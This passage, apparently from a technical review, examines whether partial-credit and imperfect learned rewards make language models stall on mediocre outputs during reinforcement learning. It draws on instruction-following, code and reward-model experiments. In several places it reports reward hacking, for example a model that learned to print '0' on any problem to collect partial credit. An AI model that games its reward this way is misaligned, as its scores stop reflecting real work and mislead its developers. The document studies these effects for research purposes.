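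Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) replied in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*. They tested more settings, including adaptation to new kinds of text, and found that results depended on how much the model explored and how they scaled the rewards. Their evidence counts against sharpening as a general explanation for the gains. Neither side tested whether intermediate rewards attract a policy, but the constant-reward experiment is still a useful control because, as with the random rewards that Oertell and colleagues used, any concentration must come from sampling or from the method.

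### Plateaus that look alike

A flat reward curve can have several causes, and more than one of them may come with low entropy. In the table, a top-reward sample is one that earns the highest reward available for its prompt.

| Cause | Reward curve | Other signs in the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Stalling | Flat at an intermediate level on the affected prompts | Most samples earn the same intermediate reward; top-reward samples become rarer than they were at the start |
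| Missing capability | Flat at whatever level the model can reach | Top-reward samples are absent from the start, even in hundreds of attempts by the initial policy |
| Penalty for leaving the initial policy | Flat below the maximum | Distance from the initial policy levels off; rewards still vary within groups |
| Decayed learning rate | Flattens on all prompts together as the rate falls | Parameter changes shrink with the schedule; rewards still vary within groups |
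| Identical rewards within groups | Flat at any level, including zero | Most groups have no spread in reward, and the reward gradient is close to zero |
| Reward hacking | Proxy reward rises or levels off near its maximum | Independent evaluation falls; high-scoring samples share a feature unrelated to quality |

The penalty can keep a policy concentrated on mediocre outputs however long it trains. If the policy can represent any distribution, the optimum under the penalty gives each output a probability proportional to π₀(y) exp(r(y)/λ). In the three-answer example with λ = 0.2, this optimum gives the verb-only answer 83% and the fully correct one 14%, for an average reward of 0.56. The correct answer's probability has still risen from its initial 1%, whereas in a stall it falls. Lowering λ to 0.1 would raise the correct answer's probability at the optimum to 68%.

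It is harder to show that a model lacks a capability, because a rare success may not appear in the sample. Chen and colleagues found that some problems the initial policy had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during ordinary training. When they updated the model only on problems with no success in eight attempts, it also solved more problems on difficult benchmarks within 256 attempts than the initial policy did. If no top-reward samples appear at the start, stalling is therefore a less likely explanation, but their absence does not prove that the model cannot learn the task.

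The responses in a group can all receive the same reward because training has stalled or because every response fails. In one run by Yu and colleagues with a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on a mathematics benchmark fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps and stayed near zero. Responses grew until they hit the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required format dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%. Most updates in this period had no variation in reward to learn from. The problem could be identified from response length and the share of properly finished answers, but not from a curve of average reward or entropy.

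Filtering prompts can keep a stall from showing up in the training logs. Cui and colleagues discarded prompts on which all eight samples were correct or all were wrong, a common way to avoid wasting computation. With partial credit, the equivalent filter would also discard any prompt on which every sample scored 0.5. Stalled prompts would then mostly drop out of training, and the average reward on the remaining prompts could keep rising.

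## Evidence from partial credit in verifiable tasks

Developers often give partial credit on tasks with several checkable requirements. *MDP-GRPO* (2026) and *RECAST* (2025) both train models to follow several instructions at once and use the share followed as the reward. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), a coding agent that passes 3 of 12 requested checks earns 0.25, provided it has not broken anything that worked before. Partial credit gives a model something to learn from when every attempt fails, but if the stalling theory carries over, it could keep the model from ever meeting all the requirements.

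### Two constraints per prompt

Shang and colleagues tested this in the language-model experiment closest to their theorem. They took 4,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset and added to each the same two constraints from IFBench, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. The partial and full-correctness rewards were the same as in the example about the sea. Neither reward depended on how well the answer served the original prompt.

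Three models were trained with GRPO for 1,000 steps, or four passes through the prompts. Each step used 16 prompts. Qwen3-1.7B produced 96 answers to each prompt, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct produced 64 and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct produced 32. The table shows which constraints each model learned.

| Model | Constraints | Starting odds | Partial reward | Full-correctness reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Start with a verb; start each word with the next letter of the alphabet | Unequal | Easier one only | Both in about half the runs, neither in the rest |
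| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Use at least 5 pronouns; start each sentence with the last word of the previous one | Unequal | Easier one only | Both |
| OLMo-2-1B-Instruct | Use at least 5 pronouns; make each sentence exactly 5 words longer than the previous one | Unequal | Easier one only | Both |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Use every standard punctuation mark; name at least 7 people from a list | Unequal | Both | Both |
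| Qwen3-1.7B | Start with a verb; count from 10 to 50 but print only multiples of 7 | Unequal | Both | Neither |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Include exactly 13 numbers; write each word on a new line | Similar | Both | Both |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Start with a verb; use at least 5 pronouns | Similar | Both | Both |
| OLMo-2-1B-Instruct | Nest quotations at least three deep; repeat no word more than 10 times | Similar | Both | Both |

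In the first three rows, partial credit raised the probability of meeting the easier constraint, while the probability of meeting the harder one stayed low. When training on the full-correctness reward succeeded, both probabilities rose. Shang and colleagues stopped after four passes because the curves had levelled off. Because they had set the learning rate to decay over eight passes, it was still at about half its peak when they stopped, so its decay does not explain the plateau.

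The table includes only the pairs of constraints that showed "representative behaviors", out of several tried for each model. It therefore shows that partial credit can leave a model satisfying only the easier constraint, but not how often this happens. The fourth and fifth rows show that unequal starting odds are not enough to cause this outcome.

### Attraction or rare samples?

The first row shows a failure to learn the alphabet rule that cannot be explained only by how rarely the model follows the rule by chance. Partial credit rewards every answer that follows the rule, whereas the full-correctness reward also requires a verb at the start. If rarity were the only obstacle, full-correctness reward should do no better than partial credit. Yet with the full-correctness reward, the model learned both constraints in about half the runs, so it did produce correct answers and could learn from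 them.

Partial credit could interfere by weakening the reinforcement of correct answers and strongly reinforcing a more common, partly correct kind. Suppose that in a group of 96 answers, 60 meet only the constraint of starting with a verb, 35 meet neither constraint and one meets both. Under the full-correctness reward, the correct answer gets an advantage of 9.7 after group normalisation. Under partial credit, it gets only 2.7, while each verb-only answer gets 0.7, for a total of 43.

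This handicap should fade once nearly every answer starts with a verb, because a lone correct answer then gets an advantage of 9.7 under partial credit too. Qwen3-1.7B produced about 1.5 million answers in each run, so even if only one in 10,000 were correct, there would have been about 150 correct answers. A plateau that lasts to the end of the run suggests that correct answers had become extremely rare, or that learning from one did little to make others more likely.

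The published curves do not settle claim (b), that attraction to mediocre outputs makes the best ones rarer. Each point is the share of successes among the 1,536 answers in a training batch, averaged over ten steps, so on a linear scale a fall from one in a thousand to one in a million would look much the same as no change.

Partial credit need not lower the probability of correct answers at all. Suppose the model decides separately whether to meet each constraint, with probabilities p₁ for the easier one and p₂ for the harder one. The average partial reward is then (p₁ + p₂)/2, and exact policy gradient gives

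dp₂/dt = ½ (p₂(1 − p₂))².

The easier constraint does not appear in this equation, so learning it cannot hold back the harder one. Under the full-correctness reward, p₁ replaces ½, which makes learning at most twice as fast. Partial credit can trap the model only if the two behaviours interfere with each other.

On Qwen3-1.7B, the two pairs that include starting with a verb fit this account. A model can start with a verb and still print six multiples of seven, and it learned to do both from partial credit. The alphabet rule constrains every word, so it is more likely to conflict with what the model learns from answers that satisfy only the verb rule. But the alphabet rule may simply be harder to learn.

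In the first three rows, the harder constraint compares each word or sentence with the previous one, so an answer of one word or one sentence meets it trivially. If the checking program accepts such answers, a model could succeed by writing very little. Credit for using five pronouns would then pull the model away from this easy solution by favouring longer answers. The trap would be real in that case, but success under the full-correctness reward would not mean that the model had learned a difficult skill.

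These runs support claim (a), that training draws a model towards common mediocre outputs, and show a plateau lasting most of a 1,000-step budget, as claim (c) requires. The results conflict on claim (d), that lowering the mediocre reward removes the delay. Removing partial credit helped in the first three rows, although in the first row it worked only about half the time, and in the other runs it left the model unable even to start reliably with a verb. In the fifth row, it prevented the model from learning either constraint.

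### A small program with exact probabilities

A simpler experiment avoids the problem of unseen rare answers because its policy is small enough to calculate every probability. Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, trained a policy to fill in three branches of a FizzBuzz program. A standard FizzBuzz program prints "Fizz" for multiples of 3, "Buzz" for multiples of 5 and "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both. Each branch pairs a divisor from 2 to 60 with one of the three words, and the program uses the first branch that matches. They tested the programs on the numbers from 1 to 60.

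A program that handles 3 and 5 but never prints "FizzBuzz" fails only on 15, 30, 45 and 60, so it gets a partial reward of 0.93. The same kind of program gets 0.97 with 3 and 7, and 0.98 with 3 and 11, where it fails only on 33. Yamashita and colleagues used GRPO to train five policies for each pair, with a budget of 512,000 sampled programs. Under partial credit, three of the five policies learned to write a correct program at least 90% of the time for 3 and 5, three did for 3 and 7, and one did for 3 and 11. The stalling theory predicts that the fewest policies will succeed with 3 and 11, because the mediocre program's reward is closest to the best there, but five runs per pair are too few to establish a trend.

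The 3-and-11 runs closely resemble the toy stall. After 153,600 programs, the policies passed 98.07% of tests on average, but gave the right output for 33 only 0.03% of the time. If they started by choosing every branch uniformly at random, they would at first have got 33 right about 4.8% of the time. Partial credit would then have made the right output for 33, which the best program needs, about 160 times rarer. This is close to claim (b), although most of the programs that got 33 right at the start would have been wrong on other inputs. One of the five policies later escaped the stall within the budget.

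Without partial credit, when only fully correct programs earned reward, none of the 15 policies reached the 90% target. A uniform starting policy samples a correct program about once in 2.8 million attempts, so most runs would never sample one. Partial credit let seven policies reach the target, though it caused the other eight to stall below it.

Yamashita and colleagues' own method avoided both failures. It prefers one program to another only if the first passes every test the second passes and at least one more. All 15 policies trained this way succeeded, after about 100,000 programs on average. When they kept the training objective but ranked programs by the number of tests passed, two of the five 3-and-11 policies failed. Counting tests therefore seems to contribute to the trap, even though the detailed test results are useful.

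### Partial credit first, full correctness later

When a model almost never answers correctly at the start of training, a developer can begin with partial credit and remove it later. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tried this on puzzles based on Manufactoria, a game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a new programming syntax for the puzzles so that no model could have seen solutions in its training data. In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B-Instruct had to write programs that accept tapes containing a given colour pattern. Before training, it solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts.

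Sun and colleagues found that rewarding a model only when its program passed every test failed, because the model had no successes to learn from. When they instead rewarded the share of tests passed, the reward rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test. They then switched to the full-correctness reward, and the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps before jumping to nearly 100%.

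The first stage counts against claim (b), because partial credit took the model from no observed successes to enough for later training to build on. But the plateau that followed resembles a stall. A program that rejects every tape passes every test where rejection is correct, so the model could easily earn an intermediate reward.

The second plateau needs a different explanation, because partly correct programs no longer received any reward. The obvious one is that fully correct programs were rare. At a success rate of 0.01%, the 768 programs in each step would include a correct one about once every 13 steps. Sun and colleagues saw a similar jump after about 200 steps when they trained the model on ball-bouncing simulations and rewarded only full correctness throughout, so a long plateau can occur without partial credit. Showing that removing partial credit caused the eventual success would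 require comparing this run with one that kept partial credit for just as long.

The method had mixed results on two other puzzle families. In one harder family, partial credit rose modestly and then levelled off, and the model never produced a full solution. In the other, the model already succeeded occasionally before training, but starting with 100 steps of partial credit still led to faster and steadier learning than using the full-correctness reward alone. A short period of partial credit can therefore help even when a model can already sample correct answers, perhaps because the period ends before the policy has concentrated on mediocre programs.

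### Fractional test rewards in code

The largest direct comparison uses ordinary programming problems and shows little sign of stalling. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* trained three models on 3,521 problems for 768 steps, with 16 programs per problem. The partial reward was the share of tests each program passed. The table gives the percentage of new problems solved, both on average per attempt and at least once in 16 attempts.

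| Model and method | One attempt: full correctness | One attempt: partial | 16 attempts: full correctness | 16 attempts: partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

In the main GRPO comparison, on the DeepSeek model, partial credit sped up early learning, but the advantage later disappeared. In all four comparisons, the model trained on partial credit solved about two percentage points fewer problems within 16 attempts. This difference is in the direction claim (b) predicts, but a stall should produce a much larger one. The two main GRPO runs had the same result, solvable or not, on 97% of the training problems. At most 52 problems were solvable only after training on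 the full-correctness reward.

The same study measured how partial credit affects the probability of a correct program. For 392 problems on which no sampled program passed every test, it took one small GRPO step and measured how much the log-probability of a known correct solution changed. This change reflects how much the gradients of the sampled programs overlap with the gradient of the correct one. Under claim (b), the log-probability should clearly fall, but the change was close to zero because individual samples pushed it in both directions and their effects largely cancelled out.

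The likely reason is that the number of tests passed was a poor guide to how close a program was to being correct. One brute-force program, for example, passed 84% of its tests before running out of time. A language model compared the failed programs with the correct solution and found that in 225 of the 392 groups, training reinforced a program with a fundamentally wrong approach while discouraging one that needed only a small repair. This can slow learning even if the model being trained does not concentrate on mediocre outputs.

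Training first on partial credit also caused no apparent lasting harm. After 256 steps of partial credit and 512 of full correctness, the DeepSeek model solved 57.8% of problems within 16 attempts, about the same as when it trained on full correctness throughout. Giving more weight to harder tests did not help. *Beyond Binary* likewise found that partial credit alone did worse than a full-correctness reward, even with more weight on harder tests. The gap was largest on harder benchmarks.

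Partial credit did much more damage when a model could get it without trying to solve the problem. In *Agnostics* (2025), Qwen3-4B received a reward of 0.2 for any Lua program that ran without an error but gave a wrong output, and 1 for passing every test. Reward from partial credit rose faster than reward from full solutions, and some programs just printed "0" whatever the problem was. By the end, the model fully solved far fewer held-out problems of the kind used in training than a comparison model did.

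This supports claim (a), and the contrast with the larger study fits the account of how prompts interact. Printing "0" works on every problem, so every prompt can reinforce the same habit, as happened with copying programs unchanged in the experiment by Ramasubramanian and colleagues. Passing 84% of the tests usually takes a program written for that problem. A uniform shortcut worth 0.2 may therefore be a stronger trap than varied partial solutions worth 0.8, although the toy model with separate outputs predicts the reverse.

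A search agent described in *What Broke & Why* provides some evidence that better outputs became rarer. Its reward was F1, which gives partial credit for overlap with the correct answer and normally gives an exact match the top score. The reward held at 0.50 while the share of exact matches fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. This fits claim (b), but the book treats it as reward hacking, and a single run cannot separate the two explanations. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) reports the opposite result for code, where only its model trained with partial credit passed any test, but that success came from just one of the 20 prompts evaluated.

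### Summed rewards with an easy part

Adding a reward for an easy goal to a reward for a hard one creates the same kind of mediocre output. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models on mathematics with 1 point for a correct answer and 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens, so a short wrong answer earned half the maximum. Within about 100 steps, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B learned to keep almost every answer short, and its accuracy dropped. Accuracy then recovered while the reward stayed the same.

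This is good evidence that a model learns the easy part first, but the delay was short compared with the 500-step run. It does not establish claim (b) either, because the best outputs were both correct and short, and accuracy can fall if long correct answers disappear, even while short correct ones become more common.

Reducing the weight on the brevity reward to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on a 7-billion-parameter model. The model began to exceed the length limit clearly more often on a hard mathematics benchmark only when the weight fell to 0.25. GRPO's group normalisation helps explain why the smaller reductions had little effect. If every answer in a group is wrong, the rewards differ only because of length, and dividing by their standard deviation cancels the weight on length.

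Giving the length point only to correct answers worked better. Accuracy on that benchmark rose from 50.2% to 53.3% with GRPO, and from 53.1% to 57.7% with a method that normalises each reward separately. This supports claim (d), because the change removes credit from short wrong answers without lowering the reward for the best ones. However, some of the gain may come from longer reasoning, since the share of answers over the length limit rose from 2.1% to 29.2% with GRPO and from 0.2% to 12.3% with the other method.

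In another task, the model learned the part worth more and neglected the other. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call software tools, with up to 3 points for a correct call and 1 for the required format. With ordinary GRPO, 76% of its outputs had the right format after 100 steps. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, none did, although the calls earned a similar or higher reward during training. This result fits the calculation that group normalisation shortens a stall, but Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to unstable training.

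### Partial credit that stays below the average

A developer can also grade wrong answers while keeping their rewards far below those of correct ones. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) used a checking program to separate correct from incorrect mathematics answers and a reward model to grade the answers within each set. Wrong answers received rewards between −α and α, while correct ones received rewards centred on 1. After training on 2,000 checkable problems with this combined reward, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 62.0% on four benchmarks, compared with 58.3% with the checker alone and 56.4% with the reward model alone.

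Most of the benefit came from grading the wrong answers. On checkable tasks, a narrow range with α = 0.05 worked best. Tao and colleagues attribute this to the noise that wider ranges add, but the theory of stalling suggests another reason. In a group of 16 answers with one correct, the average reward is about 0.06. With α = 0.05, every wrong answer scores below that average, so training makes all of them less likely, whereas with α = 0.2 the highest-scoring wrong answers would still become more likely.

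When every answer is wrong, group normalisation enlarges even these small differences in reward, so the model can still learn from them. Partial credit this small can help while no answer is correct, then stop making partly correct answers more likely soon after fully correct ones appear.

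## Evidence from training with learned reward models

Mediocre outputs are easy to identify when a checking program does the scoring, because every answer that meets one of two requirements gets the same 0.5. But a learned reward model gives almost every answer a different score, and nobody can look up which scores are wrong. Shang and colleagues therefore tested their theory indirectly. If some reward model errors are harmless, an accuracy measure that ignores them should better predict which reward model will train the best language model.

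### How harm-aware accuracy works

Harm-aware accuracy is more lenient than ranking accuracy. It counts a preference example as correct if

highest score of a dispreferred output < max(score of the preferred output, V̄),

where V̄ is the policy's average score on the same prompt, which Shang and colleagues estimate from ten sampled outputs. An output below this average should lose probability even if the reward model ranks it too high.

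Suppose a language model's answers to a prompt score 0.4 on average.

| Preferred output | Dispreferred output | Ranking accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | Correct | Correct |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | Correct | Correct |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | Error | Error |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | Error | Correct |

Ranking accuracy is 50% and harm-aware accuracy is 75%. Harm-aware accuracy depends on the policy as well as the reward model. For a weaker language model whose answers averaged 0.2, the last pair would count as an error under both measures. Harm-aware accuracy can also fail to count a harmful error. If the preferred output in the last pair is the best possible answer, training will make it rarer, but we can't tell from a preference label whether an output is excellent or just less bad than the alternative.

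The hand-worked simulation shows that harm-aware accuracy has little to do with stalling. The altered reward scores the mediocre output the same as the bad ones, so it gets one of the three kinds of pair wrong. Harm-aware accuracy does not count this error, because the policy's average under the altered reward is −0.9. Both rewards therefore have 100% harm-aware accuracy, although the policy trains about 2,000 times faster with the altered one.

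The measure also does not detect the opposite error. If the mediocre output is really as bad as the bad outputs but the reward model gives it 0.8, training stalls. Ranking accuracy and harm-aware accuracy are still both 100%, because the best output has the highest score.

A strong correlation between harm-aware accuracy and training results would therefore mainly confirm that below-average outputs do not gain probability, and would be weak evidence that mediocre outputs gain it.

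### Thirteen reward models and four language models

Shang and colleagues trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with RLOO on about 9,800 prompts from UltraFeedback. They paired each language model with each of 13 published reward models and trained each combination three times. They used a separate reward model, ArmoRM, as a stand-in for the ground truth, both to relabel the preference examples and to score the language models' answers to 500 prompts before and after training.

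Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in ground truth reward better than ranking accuracy did, but every correlation in the main experiment was below 0.4 and some were negative. Giving less weight to improbable outputs, which the theory also suggests, did not consistently help.

The table below shows rank correlations calculated from their published figures. The last two columns show how much of the best available gain a developer would lose by choosing the reward model with the highest accuracy. The first four rows come from the main experiment, and the last two rows come from variants that change the prompts or the stand-in for the ground truth.

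| Language model | Correlation, ranking accuracy | Correlation, harm-aware accuracy | Loss, ranking accuracy | Loss, harm-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.14 | 0.29 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.11 | 0.39 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.19 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 3% | 3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, WildChat prompts | −0.26 | −0.15 | 16% | 12% |
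| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Skywork as ground truth | 0.76 | 0.89 | 5% | 0% |

With 13 reward models, a rank correlation must exceed about 0.56 to differ significantly from zero at the usual 5% level, and none in the main experiment does. The clear improvements are on the two Llama models, and the smaller losses there also depend on the choice of a single reward model. Ranking accuracy always selects Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, while harm-aware accuracy selects GRM-Llama3.2-3B for three of the four language models. GRM-Llama3.2-3B was the best reward model for both Llama models but the third worst for OLMo.

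For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the two measures differ by at most two examples in 500 and rank the reward models in the same order. This language model had no instruction tuning, so its initial answers probably score below nearly all the answers in the dataset. If so, harm-aware accuracy leaves out almost no errors. The model also improved far more than the others, so its average reward must have risen well above the starting value that harm-aware accuracy uses, and the measure would soon have been out of date.

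Neither measure predicts the largest effect in the experiment, a drop in ground truth reward. On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, 12 of the reward models raised the ground truth reward by between 0.35 and 0.46, and eight of those gains were within 0.03 of one another. The remaining reward model, internlm2-1_8b-reward, lowered it by 1.9 on average, with little variation between runs. When a GPT model compared answers from before and after training, it preferred the later ones only 0.9% of the time. This reward model had a ranking accuracy of 83% and a harm-aware accuracy of 85%, both in the middle of the range. It also damaged Qwen3-1.7B-Base, but gave OLMo the largest gain of all.

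Reward hacking is the most likely explanation for this failure. But a policy that stalls on outputs the proxy overrates can also lose ground truth reward, as in the simulation, so a final score alone cannot rule out a stall. The proxy reward might help distinguish reward hacking from stalling, but the published tables include only the ground truth reward.

Ranking accuracy was an even worse predictor of the gain in ground truth reward on prompts from RewardBench 2, which *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) describes as a benchmark where a reward model must pick the best of four responses. The rank correlation between accuracy and gain was negative for three of the four language models. For OLMo it was −0.89, so ranking the reward models by accuracy nearly reversed their order by gain. RM-Gemma-2B picked the best response only 39% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, yet it produced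 OLMo's second-largest gain. The most accurate reward model on these prompts produced the smallest gain. A developer selecting by harm-aware accuracy would have made the same poor choice.

The correlations in the last row of the table are high partly because some of the reward models are related to the model that stood in for the ground truth. That model was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, and five of the 13 reward models came from the same series. Those five produced the five largest gains. A reward model that scores answers much as the stand-in does will agree with its labels and will also train a language model to produce answers that the stand-in scores highly.

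### What such short runs can show

These runs did not test any of the four claims about stalling. Shang and colleagues compared rewards before and after training but did not track the probability of mediocre or best outputs. Training was also brief. Each language model made two passes over the prompts with four samples per prompt each time, so it produced eight answers to each prompt. In the two-constraint experiment, Qwen3-1.7B produced 384 answers per prompt, with a peak learning rate ten times as high.

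A reward that later stalls can even look better in a short run. In the hand-worked simulation, the average ground truth reward rises at once under the correct reward because the policy moves from bad outputs to the mediocre one. Under the altered reward, it falls slightly at first but reaches 0.9 far sooner. The weak correlations in the main experiment are therefore not evidence against stalling either.

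However, developers also use short runs. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model after pretraining, includes a reinforcement learning stage with Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, one of the 13 reward models. The released model is the checkpoint from iteration 29 of that stage. A stall that begins after hundreds of updates would not affect such a run, so claim (c), that the delay is long compared with a real training budget, may matter less here than in long training on checkable tasks.

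### Rewards with low variance from the start

Razin and colleagues tested a different cause of slow training. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on example answers, then trained it with RLOO on UltraFeedback prompts, again with ArmoRM as the ground truth. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own outputs and outputs from the dataset. They made a sixth by multiplying the ground truth reward by 0.001 on half of the prompts, which lowers the variance but keeps every ranking correct.

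| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own outputs | Accuracy on dataset outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's outputs | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained only on dataset outputs | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Ground truth, scaled down on half the prompts | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| Ground truth | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the scaled-down reward raised the ground truth reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of these proxies raised the ground truth reward more than training on the ground truth reward did. With longer training, the ground truth reward levelled off sooner under the proxies, and it sometimes fell because of reward hacking.

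After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the increase in the reward used for training and 0.83 with the increase in the ground truth reward. The ground truth increase had a correlation of −0.28 with the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own outputs and −0.51 with its accuracy on dataset outputs. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the ground truth increase, at 0.94. These figures come from a few reward models, one of which Razin and colleagues built to be accurate but make training slow, so the negative correlations partly reflect the design.

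Variance correlated less strongly with the ground truth gain in their other experiments. The correlation was 0.41 with Pythia-1B and 0.39 with a different ground truth model. It fell to 0.26 when they fine-tuned the initial policy on the same data as the reward models, which made the variances of the trained reward models similar.

This supports the theorem that low reward variance slows training, but the mechanism differs from attraction to mediocre outputs. Multiplying every reward for a prompt by a constant c also multiplies every advantage and the gradient by c. With one prompt and no penalty for drifting, the policy follows the same path but takes 1/c times as long. At c = 0.001, training is a thousand times slower, but the scaling does not favor worse outputs over better ones any more than before, and the best output need not lose probability during training.

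Adding a penalty further reduces the influence of the scaled-down prompts. Razin and colleagues used a penalty weight of 0.05. When the reward is scaled by 0.001, that penalty is as strong relative to the reward as one with a weight of 50 would be with the original reward. On those prompts, the training objective therefore mostly keeps the policy where it started.

In a toy stall, by contrast, the variance starts high and collapses as the policy concentrates. Razin and colleagues reported the variance for the initial policy, and one epoch in their software covers only half of the prompts. Their correlations therefore describe the first part of training, before such a collapse is likely.

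The proxy's early success over the ground truth is consistent with Theorem 2, which proves that a wrong reward can train faster than the correct one, but reward variance could explain it more simply. Razin and colleagues scaled every reward to have a total variance of about 1 across prompts and outputs. For the ground truth reward, only 0.26 of that variance was between answers to the same prompt, compared with 0.63 for the reward model trained only on the policy's outputs. The rest was between prompts, so it could not help the policy choose a better answer. The reward model could therefore give a stronger signal even if it had no special tendency to mark down mediocre answers.

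High reward variance speeds up progress on the proxy reward, whether or not the proxy is accurate. Razin and colleagues trained a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B with each of four published reward models. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance, and training with it raised the proxy reward by 0.87 but the ground truth reward by only 0.24, the smallest gain of the four. Training with GRM-Llama-3.2-3B raised the proxy reward by 0.42 and the ground truth reward by 0.27. The best reward model also varied between language models.

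### How well accuracy predicts training elsewhere

Other experiments find that ranking accuracy is an unreliable guide, but the strength of the correlation varies. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. They then used each model in turn as the ground truth for the other nine. Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the results of PPO training and 0.75 with the results of best-of-n sampling, which generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

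These correlations are much higher than those in the main experiment by Shang and colleagues, probably because the ten reward models differed mainly in how many wrong labels they had learned from. Published reward models also differ in their data, size and training method, so two with the same accuracy can make very different errors.

Wen and colleagues also studied which preference pairs are most informative. The best predictor for PPO was accuracy on pairs of a highly ranked and a middling answer, while for best-of-n sampling it was accuracy on pairs of a middling and a poor answer. Their explanation is that PPO changes the policy more aggressively, so errors among high-scoring answers matter more.

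The comparison between good and middling answers also matters in the theory of stalling, but in a different way. A stall requires the reward model to rank the best answer above a middling one and still give the middling one an above-average score. If the reward model ranks the middling answer higher, the policy will settle on it even without a stall. Accuracy does not measure whether a middling answer scores above average, so the finding about PPO does not show that stalls occur.

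*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) reports a result that looks closer to the theory. In tests with rewards for relevance, factuality and completeness, language models did best when trained with moderately accurate reward models rather than the most accurate ones. Beneficial errors could cause this pattern, but so could higher reward variance. We would need to know whether the less accurate reward models specifically gave lower rewards to mediocre answers that the policy already produced often to tell these explanations apart.

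More recent tests give a mixed picture:

- *R-Align* (2026) studied generative reward models, which write out a rationale with their judgement. Accuracy had a correlation of only 0.37 with the performance of the trained language models, while a score that also took the quality of the rationale into account reached 0.95. All the accuracies lay between about 73% and 76%, which left little room for a strong correlation.
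- *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared three benchmarks of how well reward models capture individual users' preferences. Their rankings had correlations of 0.03 to 0.37 with the results of PPO training. For best-of-n sampling the correlations were no better, at 0.09 to 0.26.
- *PRMB* (2026) found a correlation of 0.63 between RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-n results in counselling dialogues, although this was not quite statistically significant. That test involved no further training of the language model.

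Reward variance, reward hacking and a mismatch between test and training prompts can all weaken the link between accuracy and performance, so the low correlations are not specific evidence for stalling. They are still a good reason not to choose a reward model by accuracy alone.

### Errors that many outputs share

The theorem applies to a proxy reward that is wrong for only one output. A learned reward model makes errors on nearly every output, and the effect of those errors depends on whether similar outputs share them.

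Wen and colleagues start from the simplest case, in which the proxy reward equals the ground truth reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. If the ground truth rewards have variance σ_r² and the noise has variance σ², the share of an apparent improvement that is real is

σ_r² / (σ_r² + σ²) = cos²(π(1 − accuracy)).

At an accuracy of 83%, this share is about 74%. If the errors of internlm2-1_8b-reward were independent noise, most of any gain in its score should have been real, but the ground truth reward of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct fell sharply. Wen and colleagues also found cases that the noise model did not fit. Stronger optimisation did almost no damage when one reward model served as the ground truth. With another, the ground truth reward fell under nearly every proxy, even though the accuracies were similar.

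Independent errors are also unlikely to prevent a stall. Suppose a language model has 1,000 equally likely mediocre answers, and the reward model's errors on them are independent with a standard deviation of 0.2. The average error across these answers is then only about 0.006, so their average reward stays middling. To steer the policy away from them, the reward model would have to score most of them lower together.

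Reward models do make these shared errors. *One Bias After Another* (2026) studies persistent biases in reward models and examines whether they give higher scores to text that is more typical of a particular language model. But a bias rarely affects only mediocre answers. A reward model that scores long answers too low would mark down padded answers and also thorough ones that deserve a high score. Developers sometimes add a shared adjustment on purpose. In *Rufus-Air*, for example, the training reward includes a penalty that grows linearly with length. Such a penalty helps the best answers only if they are shorter than the mediocre ones.

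The errors that matter also change during training. The reward model stays fixed, but the policy starts to produce different outputs, on which the reward model may be less reliable. Razin and colleagues trained a reward model only on dataset outputs, and it ranked 76% of pairs correctly on such outputs but only 59% on the policy's own. An error on an answer the policy almost never gives is harmless at first, but it can become important once training makes that answer common. An answer can also go from above average to below average as the policy improves, even though its score stays the same.

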